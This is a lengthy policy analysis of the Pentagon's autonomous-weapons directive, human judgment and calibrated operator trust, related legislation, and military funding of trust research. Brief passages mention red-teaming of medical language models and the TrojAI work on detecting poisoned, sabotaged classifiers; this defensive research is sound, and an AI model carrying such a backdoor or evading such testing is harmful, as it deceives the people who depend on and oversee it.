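The central text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive's main rule is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Its glossary does not define that phrase.

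The directive permits both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, takes the directive to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but that the weapon can then operate by itself (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

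Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. The drone is autonomous under the directive because a model of tank is not a specific group of targets. It would be semi-autonomous if she had picked out one column of tanks. Before launch, she judges that the area contains enemy tanks and little that the drone could mistake for them, and that the drone will work in the expected weather, but she does not approve individual strikes.

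This requires a different kind of trust from the kind most experiments have measured. In those experiments, a person usually reviews a machine's outputs one at a time, and good resolution helps that person pick out the wrong ones. The officer has to forecast how the drone will perform over a whole mission. She needs to know that it is reliable over open desert and unreliable near a town. If a column of refugees enters the area after launch, she may have no chance to act on that knowledge.

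Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't use the phrase "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack.

The word "trust" does not appear either. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. This confidence is the institution's, and an individual operator may have much more or less.

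The directive also binds AI-enabled weapons to two earlier documents. The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last three bear most directly on calibration:

- Traceable: the people involved have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed.
- Reliable: the AI has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses throughout its life.
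- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The other document, the Responsible AI pathway of 2022, makes "warfighter trust" one of its six tenets and sets the goal of justified confidence among operators. This is close to calibrated trust, because confidence in a weapon that keeps failing isn't justified.

### What escapes the senior review

The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon twice. The head of research joins them before formal development, and the head of acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also exempts four categories:

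- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

A Patriot battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles appears to fit the second category. The Pentagon has reason to exempt such systems, because nobody can deliberate over a missile that is seconds away. The rules on testing and training still apply to them. But the best-documented deaths linked to overtrust involved a system of this kind.

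The exemption from review for semi-autonomous weapons depends on an operator really selecting the targets. If software proposes 480 targets in a shift and an officer approves nearly all of them unchecked, the software has in practice chosen the targets, even though she formally selected them. Automation bias can therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon behave like an autonomous one without triggering the review. It would help to limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour and to record how many she rejects.

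Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, makes the more modest proposal of updating the existing definitions. The wider definition would fit the evidence on overtrust better, since an operator can accept a wrong target from a planning program as easily as from a missile battery.

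Outsiders can't judge how well the review works. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the nine-country survey on automation bias, was updating the directive for the Pentagon before the 2023 revision. He confirmed at the time that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Congress now gets more information. Basumallik and colleagues describe laws that require yearly reports on approvals until the end of 2029 and written notice within 30 days of any waiver.

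### Turning the rule into a test

Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs the review, officials must verify that its controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The directive requires tests to be realistic, include what an enemy might do, and continue after fielding when the software or the surroundings change. But it doesn't specify what operators have to do to pass.

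It leaves that to other offices. The Pentagon's AI office and its research office must turn the ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements", and the AI office also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons. CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust, published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons in 2025. The research on trust suggests what testers could measure for each of the directive's requirements:

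| The directive's requirement | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations | How closely their predictions match its results in each set of conditions |
| Controls are understandable and show the weapon's status | How often operators know which mode it is in and what it will do next |
| Operators can exercise judgment over force | How often they accept right targets and wrong ones (H and F), or launch in suitable and unsuitable conditions |
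| Operators can deactivate the weapon | The share of bad attacks they stop in time, and the share of good ones they stop needlessly |

Each measure compares what people believe or do with how the weapon performs, so a trust questionnaire alone would satisfy none of these requirements. Testers would need to see the weapon fail, or stage failures, while a crew is operating it.

AI models that aren't part of a weapon will be assessed separately. A 2025 law gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the assessment must cover performance, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. None of these directly measures how well people use the model. The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in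 a year, so a specialised targeting tool with 200 users could be exempt from compulsory assessment.

Testing also takes staff and money. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). That office evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the directive's testing standards. Testing the crew and the weapon together costs more than testing the software alone, because it requires trained operators and many repeated trials, so it would be an obvious place to save.

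### British and NATO wording

An article on The Cove compares the terms allies use for the human role. The November 2024 version of Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while its surrounding policy framework refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. That wording closely follows the first of the Pentagon's 2020 principles.

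These words would lead testers to measure different things. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, so testers would check whether she launches a weapon only in conditions where it works. Oversight suggests that someone keeps watching, so testers would also measure how often that person notices a mistake. Control suggests that the person can also intervene. In practice the differences may be small, because each text lets the armed forces decide what is "appropriate" or suits the context, and none of the quoted phrases includes a measurable standard.

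### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. His AI strategy memo from the same day put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want.

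The human-judgment requirement still appears to be in force, although Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that the memo had "apparently removed" it. In June the president ordered an update of the directive that contains the requirement, and a Pentagon official later cited the directive as current policy. But the requirement is only a policy, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points out that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore depends on a rule that its customer can change.

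According to Liang, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Human Rights Watch describes the company's red line as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The directive permits weapons that attack without further human involvement once a person has activated them, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether the Pentagon would follow its own rules.

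Part of the dispute is about who should decide how much trust a model deserves. The Pentagon knows the mission and can test the model in it, while the company knows how it trained the model and where the model failed the company's tests. Vendors usually have a reason to encourage more trust in their products, but this one wanted its customer to rely on the product less. That is some evidence that the product had limits, although the company may also have had ethical or commercial reasons. A shared record of test results would help settle whether the model is reliable enough for a given weapon, but not whether a machine should make that choice at all.

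### The June memorandum and the missing revision

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. Yearly review makes sense for calibrating trust, because rules about a system's limits can go out of date as quickly as an operator's experience of it.

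The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which depends on people as well as software. Its references to trust and confidence have little to do with calibration. "Trust" means the public's trust in the military, and "full confidence" means confidence that AI tools will be available when the armed forces need them, not that their answers will be right.

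Several of its orders could still affect calibration. Agencies had until 3 October to develop a curriculum that covers AI's limitations and to submit standard testing methods for review. Companies must not be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unannounced changes is useful for trust, because an operator who has learned a model's weaknesses may be wrong about them after an update she wasn't told about. The ban on disabling a system is riskier, because a company that found a dangerous fault could only warn the government, and the people who had planned their mission around the system would decide whether to stop using it.

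Nobody outside the government can say how the revised directive treats human judgment until its text is public. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth during the summer to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS he had not yet received a reply. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried. He expects the armed forces to insist on weapons that work, but also thinks Congress could usefully put human decisions about force into law. His first point is reasonable for the machine itself, but the Patriot shootings show that how much crews trust it also matters.

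The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### What Congress may require

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Liang reports that the bill would require weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't specify what human judgment would involve.

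The committee adopted substantial parts of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill comes closer than the directive to what the research on trust would recommend:

- The testing office would publish benchmarks for how well people and machines perform as a team.
- Operators would need a certificate in human-machine teaming, and retraining after software updates.
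- Regular assessments would check that operators can still identify targets without the machine.
- Operators could report an unreliable weapon or poor controls without fear of reprisal.
- A central repository would collect failures and near misses, including cases where a system chose a wrong target but nobody fired.

The repository could provide a count of the mistakes that people caught, which combat incidents have lacked. Investigators could then begin to estimate what share of a system's mistakes operators accept. The count would still be incomplete, because a crew can't report a mistake it never noticed.

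The bill's definition of "ultimate human responsibility" is weaker than the bill's title suggests. It includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or end an attack, but only "when appropriate given system design". A missile built without a radio link could meet this definition even though nobody could recall it. The bill also provides for certifying weapons that select and attack targets without supervision. Small Wars Journal reported that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of people from the kill chain, which overstates its effect if the amendment keeps the bill's qualifications.

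The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and would require procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Knowing who is responsible may make officers more careful, but it doesn't give them better information or more time.

None of this had become law by mid-October. MeriTalk reported that a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. As of 15 October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

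### Does training produce the right amount of trust?

The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained, and the training must cover a weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The experience of Patriot crews is good evidence for this rule, because their training left out a known fault and led them to trust the system too much.

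Practice can also raise trust without making it more accurate. F-16 pilots came to trust their collision-avoidance system more after practising automatic recoveries, but the practice didn't teach them how often the system would fail in a real emergency. Trainees should therefore see failures as well as successes, and learn how common the failures are. If a detector is wrong once in 100 cases, but instructors make it wrong once in four to give trainees enough practice spotting errors, trainees may leave the course checking it far too much. The drone experiments give some reason to expect this, because early mistakes made people reject good advice later. Instructors could reduce the problem by telling trainees the real rate and ending the course with realistic sessions.

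A certificate that an operator has completed training shows none of this. It would be better to require her to tell right outputs from wrong ones at the end of the course and again after each major update. Kelly's assessments of manual skill would help too, since someone who can't identify an aircraft herself has little basis for rejecting the machine's answer. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes such skills.

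### Does transparency support judgment?

The directive sets modest requirements for an operator's screen, which must give "transparent feedback on system status" and make clear what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do by itself. Strong evidence supports these requirements. If Hawley's account of the second Patriot shooting is right, a clear display of the batteries' mode might have prevented it.

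A separate rule requires technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this means staff must be able to explain the system, not that the system must explain each choice to its operator. Kelly's bill goes further and would give operators sufficient information about a weapon's "decision logic". The evidence that such information helps is mixed. Seeing an agent's reasons often helped operators in Army experiments, but ambiguous details made them more complacent, and in simpler tasks explanations helped little more than advice alone.

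A rule that fitted this evidence would require systems to give operators information they can check, such as the age of the intelligence behind a target, and would require designers to show that this information helps operators reject wrong targets. The American strike on a girls' school in Iran reportedly relied on outdated data that labelled the school a military site, according to NOTUS. A display explaining why the site matched that label would have made the mistake more convincing, but one showing when the data was last checked might have raised doubt.

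### Can a human intervene?

The directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is demanding because the operator needs more than a stop button. She also needs a working connection, and she has to notice that something is wrong and act in time. If the connection works during 90 percent of bad attacks, she notices 60 percent of those, and she acts in time on 70 percent of the ones she notices, she will stop about 38 percent of bad attacks (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378). A faster button would not help with the attacks she doesn't notice.

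The evidence suggests that noticing a problem and reacting in time are both difficult. Patriot crews had between a few seconds and a minute to react. In the simulated drone missions with a supposed software pilot, most crews missed the cyber-attack. A person supervising several machines may be watching one when another goes wrong, and the better the machines usually perform, the less reason she has to watch each one.

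Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. "Largely" may be too strong, since commanders can still slow the pace of attacks or give each operator fewer weapons. But they can't easily add a radio link or a longer warning time. When a realistic test shows that operators can't step in fast enough, the armed forces should restrict where and when the weapon may attack rather than rely on its operator to catch mistakes.

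## What has reached civilian life?

Military research on trust has reached civilian life most clearly through a questionnaire that civilian researchers now use to study cars, medical apps and virtual assistants. The military has also funded work on explaining AI to radiologists, and researchers have tried applying a checklist for intelligence reports to airport security software. There is little evidence that any of these has made civilians' trust better calibrated.

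Other civilian ideas resemble military ones without coming from them. Civil aviation and process control (the running of industrial plants) developed much of the same thinking, often earlier. Showing that an idea moved from military to civilian use therefore requires a contract, a citation or a person linking the two.

### The Air Force's questionnaire

The 12-statement trust scale's move from military to civilian research is well documented. The Air Force paid a team in Buffalo, New York, to develop it under a contract for "Crew Systems for Information Warfare", and civilian researchers began using it after a journal published it in 2000. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI. Of these, 156 (13.5 percent) cite the scale.

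A study can cite a scale without using it. Benk and colleagues read the 128 most-cited studies and found that 17 used the scale, more than used any other questionnaire, while 35 used their own questions. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) similarly found, in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, that it was the most popular scale with a named source, but that homemade scales were more common. One of that review's five authors worked at the US Air Force Academy, so people as well as questionnaires link military and civilian research.

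Even a study that reports adapting the scale may keep little of it. *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020) adapted its survey partly from the Air Force scale, but asked people how eager they were to adopt new technology and whether they would let a child under five ride alone in a self-driving car. Neither question resembles any of the scale's 12 statements.

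Questions with similar wording can also have different origins. Benk and colleagues describe a much-cited 2015 study by Choi and Ji, who asked people whether self-driving cars were "dependable" and "reliable" and whether they could trust them overall. Three of the Air Force statements are nearly identical to these questions, but Choi and Ji adapted theirs from research on online shopping.

The scale drew on civilian research. Jian and colleagues modelled their experiments on a study of comfort and took some of their words from earlier questionnaires. They kept the word "familiarity" for continuity with that work, although their raters had judged it unrelated to trust. The scale therefore includes the statement "I am familiar with the system", which fits the other statements least well.

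*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works on civilian AI. Its 270 participants each read a short story about one of three AI systems, which performed either well or badly. In one story, an assistant had recommended a phone plan that had poor reception and tied the customer in for six months.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | System performed badly | System performed well |
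|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| Phone-plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| Medical diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 |

The scale showed a large difference every time. This was an easy test, because the stories made it obvious which systems were bad, and nobody had to use one. The results also can't show that trust was calibrated, since the stories don't establish that a good self-driving car deserves a score of 4.55 out of 7 rather than 6.

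*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The usual single total fit their answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fit acceptably. Army researchers found the same split in their own data. Civilians who adopted the scale and add all 12 answers into one total have therefore adopted this weakness too.

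Some newer questionnaires have moved away from it. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, based theirs on a theory of trust between people. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, built one for health advice because they found that existing scales measured trust in technology generally. A patient deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice about chest pain needs to judge that particular advice, whatever she thinks of chatbots in general.

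### Explanations for X-rays and cars

DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the medical imaging work at Rutgers University, where researchers tried to explain how an AI diagnosed collapsed lungs. Turek describes it as a collaboration with the manufacturer GE Healthcare. He says the work was relevant to the military because collapsed lungs are a common battlefield injury.

In the experiment, reported in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the software showed the doctor four earlier cases alongside each X-ray: a collapsed lung the AI had found, one it had missed, a healthy lung it had recognised, and one it had wrongly flagged. It chose cases that would lead a simple learning program to the same answer the AI had given on the new X-ray. Heat maps showed which parts of each image had influenced the AI.

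The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student. On average, they predicted the AI's answer correctly in six of eight cases. They then saw more X-rays with the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They said yes in 46 of the 64 cases where the AI was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong.

Folke and colleagues take this as a sign of appropriate trust, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped. Everyone saw heat maps, so there was no group without explanations. DARPA's evaluation plan had called for one. Adding the four example cases made no reliable difference to what participants certified. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong diagnosis, they said they agreed with it. A doctor with no explanation could compare the AI's diagnosis with her own in the same way. The experiment also took place online,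 with X-rays from a public dataset, and is far from use on patients.

DARPA funded driving research at the University of California, Berkeley, that addressed a civilian problem from the start. Turek reports that letting people advise a self-driving system through written rules improved both safety and trust. The computer-vision conference papers he cites are evidence about a research method, not about cars on sale.

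Software and data from these programmes are also publicly available. The company Kitware publishes XAITK, an open collection of tools from the explainable AI programme, and Arizona State University hosts data from the ASIST experiments in *Minecraft*. Civilians can use both, but public release doesn't show how many do or whether the tools improve their decisions.

### From intelligence reports to airport security

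The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for judging AI systems. Its nine criteria, which include describing how credible the sources are and communicating uncertainty, began as standards for judging reports written by intelligence analysts, according to ASU News' *Trust, but verify*. The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, paid researchers at Arizona State University to find out whether the same criteria could identify trustworthy AI.

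Airport security officers from Phoenix, San Diego and Las Vegas volunteered for a test in which they compared faces with identity photographs. They had advice from a simulated AI, which the researchers had designed to score either high or low on the MAST criteria. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 177 specialists who used this system or one that summarised text. The high-scoring versions generally got higher MAST ratings, and people who rated a system higher also trusted it more.

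But Salehi and colleagues warn that higher ratings may not lead to better joint performance. An agency that bought software based on its MAST score might get a system its officers like but catch no more false identities. The link between the ratings and trust may also be partly circular, because someone with a good overall impression of a system is likely to give it high marks on both.

### Civil aviation

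In September 2022 Javorsek gave his briefing on calibrated trust at a meeting of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. He spoke as an Air Force test commander and had earlier managed DARPA's air combat programme. According to FAA's *17th Annual Verification and Validation Summit* (2022), 260 people attended the two-day meeting. Javorsek compared working with AI to training a horse, which has a mind of its own, and said that testers had to balance trusting AI too much against trusting it too little. The talk is a documented route for military ideas and vocabulary to reach civil aviation, but it isn't evidence that the FAA now tests or certifies anything differently.

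Collision avoidance has a longer civilian history. Javorsek's timeline dates ground proximity warnings to 1971 and the system that keeps aircraft from hitting each other to 1981, while Auto-GCAS entered service in 2014. NASA, which helped develop Auto-GCAS, later adapted it for small aircraft and tested a version that ran on a smartphone. The findings about F-16 pilots' trust may not apply to private pilots, who have no squadron in which to hear about the system's saves and faults and so could develop trust quite differently.

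NASA also studies trust for civilian purposes. Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie (2021) describe research on how people calibrate their trust in increasingly autonomous systems, part of work on new kinds of air transport. They call the field "human-autonomy teaming", as the Army does, but the shared term doesn't show who influenced whom.

### Article 14 and NIST

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. Those people must also be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it.

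This resembles the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, but the text shows no sign of a military source. The article cites no research, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s in NASA-supported research on aircraft cockpits. Military and civilian researchers had both used it for two decades before the Act, so it could have reached European lawmakers by many routes.

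Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the automation had failed to report.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American civilian agency, addressed users' trust in a 2021 draft report by Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*. Stanton and Jensen propose that trust depends on how much each of a system's qualities matters for the task, so accuracy matters more in medical diagnosis than in choosing music. Lee and See had also tied trust to the task, but a civilian agency paid for their review, so the similarity isn't evidence that the idea came from military research.

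NIST has a documented link with DARPA on another subject, poisoned classifiers. Turek describes a collaboration on them between DARPA's explainable AI programme and TrojAI, a programme run by the intelligence agencies' research arm. NIST hosts TrojAI's website. This work helps testers find sabotaged models, but it doesn't measure whether users trust a model appropriately.

### Commercial models in military use

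Methods also move from civilian companies to the armed forces. Javorsek proposes measuring combat software by hours per disengagement, a measure adapted from the miles per disengagement that makers of self-driving cars report.

Language models have greatly increased this reverse flow. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that initially gave staff access to Google's Gemini. The companies had developed these models for general use and tested them with methods from civilian AI research. Two of the main methods are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail.

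The Pentagon has adopted red-teaming for its own trials. In January 2025 it reported that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts had tested three language models meant to summarise notes and answer medical questions in military medicine. They found over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped run similar public events, conducted the trial. The term "red team" came from Cold War military exercises, so the idea has passed from the military to civilians and back.

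Measuring whether officers' trust is calibrated requires many examples of a machine's mistakes, which benchmarks could supply. But a benchmark score measures only the model's performance, so testers would also have to record which of its right and wrong answers officers accept.

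## How have military aims shaped what was studied?

Military aims have clearly influenced the goals of trust research and which people and machines researchers study. There is less evidence that these aims have distorted the findings, and researchers with military funding have published many results that their sponsors can't have wanted. Companies and civilian agencies also want people to adopt their machines, so some of the same effects would probably appear without military money.

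Military funding could affect which questions researchers ask, which people they study and which results they publish. For comparison, a bus company that pays for research on trust in automatic brakes will probably get studies of bus drivers. The findings may be sound, but they won't cover what cyclists think of the brakes, and the company may not publish a study in which the brakes did badly. A convincing test of the military's influence would compare military-funded studies with civilian-funded ones from the same years. Without that comparison, the best evidence comes from budgets, calls for proposals and the studies themselves.

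### How often Pentagon research plans mention trust

In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) at Georgetown's CSET looked for trust research in the documents that the armed services and DARPA used to justify their 2020 research budgets to Congress. They counted 2,312 lines of basic, applied and advanced research, and used a keyword search to class 789 as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the autonomy lines (2.3 percent) and 11 of the AI lines (3.8 percent).

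Many of those lines of research involved no operator whose trust could matter. The keywords for autonomy included "algorithm" and "predictive", and those for AI included "image processing". Counting only research on people working with machines would be fairer, but Konaev and colleagues found no straightforward way to identify it by keyword.

The word "trust" is also an imperfect guide to what was studied. In their 2021 study, Konaev and colleagues note that other descriptions used related terms such as "reliability" and "explainability", which they consider elements of trust but not synonyms for it. The word can also appear in descriptions of work that isn't about people's trust. DARPA's budget entry for Assured Autonomy, a programme on proving that learning systems are safe, refers to systems that "can be trusted to operate safely", which is a claim about the machines rather than anyone's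 attitude to them.

CSET offers two explanations for the low counts. One is that technology has outpaced the research, most of which concerns older automation that follows fixed rules. The other is that trust is hard to define and measure, so defence researchers prefer to "build trust into the system" by making it more transparent, explainable and reliable. Both explanations could apply equally to civilian research, which faces the same new technology and measurement problems. But a funder that needs a working weapon has an extra reason to spend its money on the machine, because a more reliable machine is useful even though its operators may still not know when it will fail.

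### What trust research has cost

The Pentagon's funding for trust research is spread across its budget, but some figures are public. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) covers XAI and Human-Machine Symbiosis, a programme to help machines work with people as colleagues. Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for defence contractors, reports the funding for CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust. The BIO5 Institute at the University of Arizona and the Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* page each give the amount of a university award.

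| Programme | Public figure |
|---|---|
| XAI | $17.4 million in 2018, $18.8 million in 2019, $26.1 million requested for 2020 |
| Human-Machine Symbiosis | $8.6 million in 2019, $16.9 million requested for 2020 |
| CaTE | About $20 million for the pilot |
| ASIST | $7.5 million for one Arizona team |
| CAML | $135,030 for one Arizona project, 2021–2022 |

Adding these up would not give the cost of studying trust, because much of the money paid for software. Eleven of XAI's twelve teams built explainable systems, and the other specialised in the psychology of explanation. Even with software included, the sums are small by military standards. Defense One (2025) reported that the Army alone was asking for $486 million for basic AI research and development. CaTE's whole allotment is about 4 percent of that request.

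### More trust or better-calibrated trust?

DARPA's air combat programme aims to "increase trust in combat autonomy", according to the summary on its *ACE* page. DARPA (2019) used almost the same words when it announced the programme, and SoarTech, the contractor that led the first phase of the trust research, also wrote of increasing operators' trust. According to CSET, the programme's manager said the AlphaDogfight Trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", whether the human or the machine won. But pilots should have trusted the software less if it had lost every fight.

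DARPA words its aims more carefully in its fuller description of ACE, where it promises to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a programme judged by rising trust would count a justified fall as a failure.

However, the way a programme is described does not reliably show what it studies. In its budget entry for XAI, DARPA told Congress that users and senior leaders had to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI. That goal concerns adoption, but the programme's evaluation plan included testing whether users knew when not to trust a system. Similarly, in its launch announcement for CAML, DARPA complained that machines' inability to assess their own competence "reduces trust", although that inability often should reduce trust. The programme then set out to build systems that would report when they were likely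 to fail.

Other parts of the Pentagon have explicitly asked for calibrated trust. Konaev and colleagues report that one Air Force project in the 2020 budget aimed to "understand, quantify, and calibrate trust factors" that affect how airmen work with autonomous systems. CaTE's full name also includes the word "calibrated".

The emphasis on increasing trust may have had more effect on how researchers interpret their results. Smith and Schnell reported higher trust as a benefit in their flight experiment, although nothing in the design showed that the pilots had trusted the software too little. Even those who want more trust research often argue for it as a way to get machines into service. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?*, which presents CSET's findings, suggests that such research could "accelerate the development and fielding" of intelligent systems.

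### The people a mistake would harm

Military trust research is mostly about operators, and the people a machine's mistake would kill rarely take part. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of the Pentagon's calls for research proposals, describes a 2010 DARPA call for a camera that could recognise what people were doing. In one example, a boy carries an object towards a soldier, and the system should predict that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real operation the soldier might shoot the boy. He has the most to lose from a wrong prediction, but he appears in the call only as something for the camera to interpret.

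By contrast, DARPA has taken a close interest in users' feelings. In 2020 it sought ways to estimate the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera from the wearer's voice and movements, and from the faces of other people in view.

Leaving out the people at risk affects research on operators too, because the harm to them helps determine how far an operator should rely on a machine. Suppose a program gives a probability p that a vehicle is hostile. If firing on a harmless vehicle does harm C, and holding fire against a hostile one does harm M, firing does less expected harm when

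p > C ÷ (C + M)

If firing on a harmless vehicle is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent chance that the vehicle is hostile. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent. Two officers who both correctly believe that the program is right 80 percent of the time could therefore decide differently, because they weigh the mistakes differently. The law of war also limits such trade-offs. Scoring people in an experiment only by their share of right answers treats both mistakes as equally bad, a moral judgment that researchers may make without noticing.

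Military funding isn't the only reason for this gap. The experiment on collapsed lungs concerned a civilian use of AI as well as a military one, but it tested radiology residents, not patients. The Air Force's Trust and Influence portfolio has also covered how air strikes affect people's attitudes, which is a different subject from how a machine's errors affect them.

### Fewer people, more machines

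DARPA wants ACE to let a single pilot "increase lethality" by directing several uncrewed aircraft. For a project in the 2020 budget, the Army likewise promised teams of people and software with "reduced numbers of soldiers as well as risks to them", as Konaev and colleagues report. Keeping soldiers out of danger is a good reason to want smaller crews, but researchers go wrong when they take the smaller crew for granted and ask only how to make it work.

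Each student in Shaw's drone experiment had four drones, so the experiment could show how accuracy figures affected the students' trust, but not whether two students with two drones each would have caught more mistakes. An experiment that varied both the number of people and the display could show whether better calibration makes up for a smaller crew.

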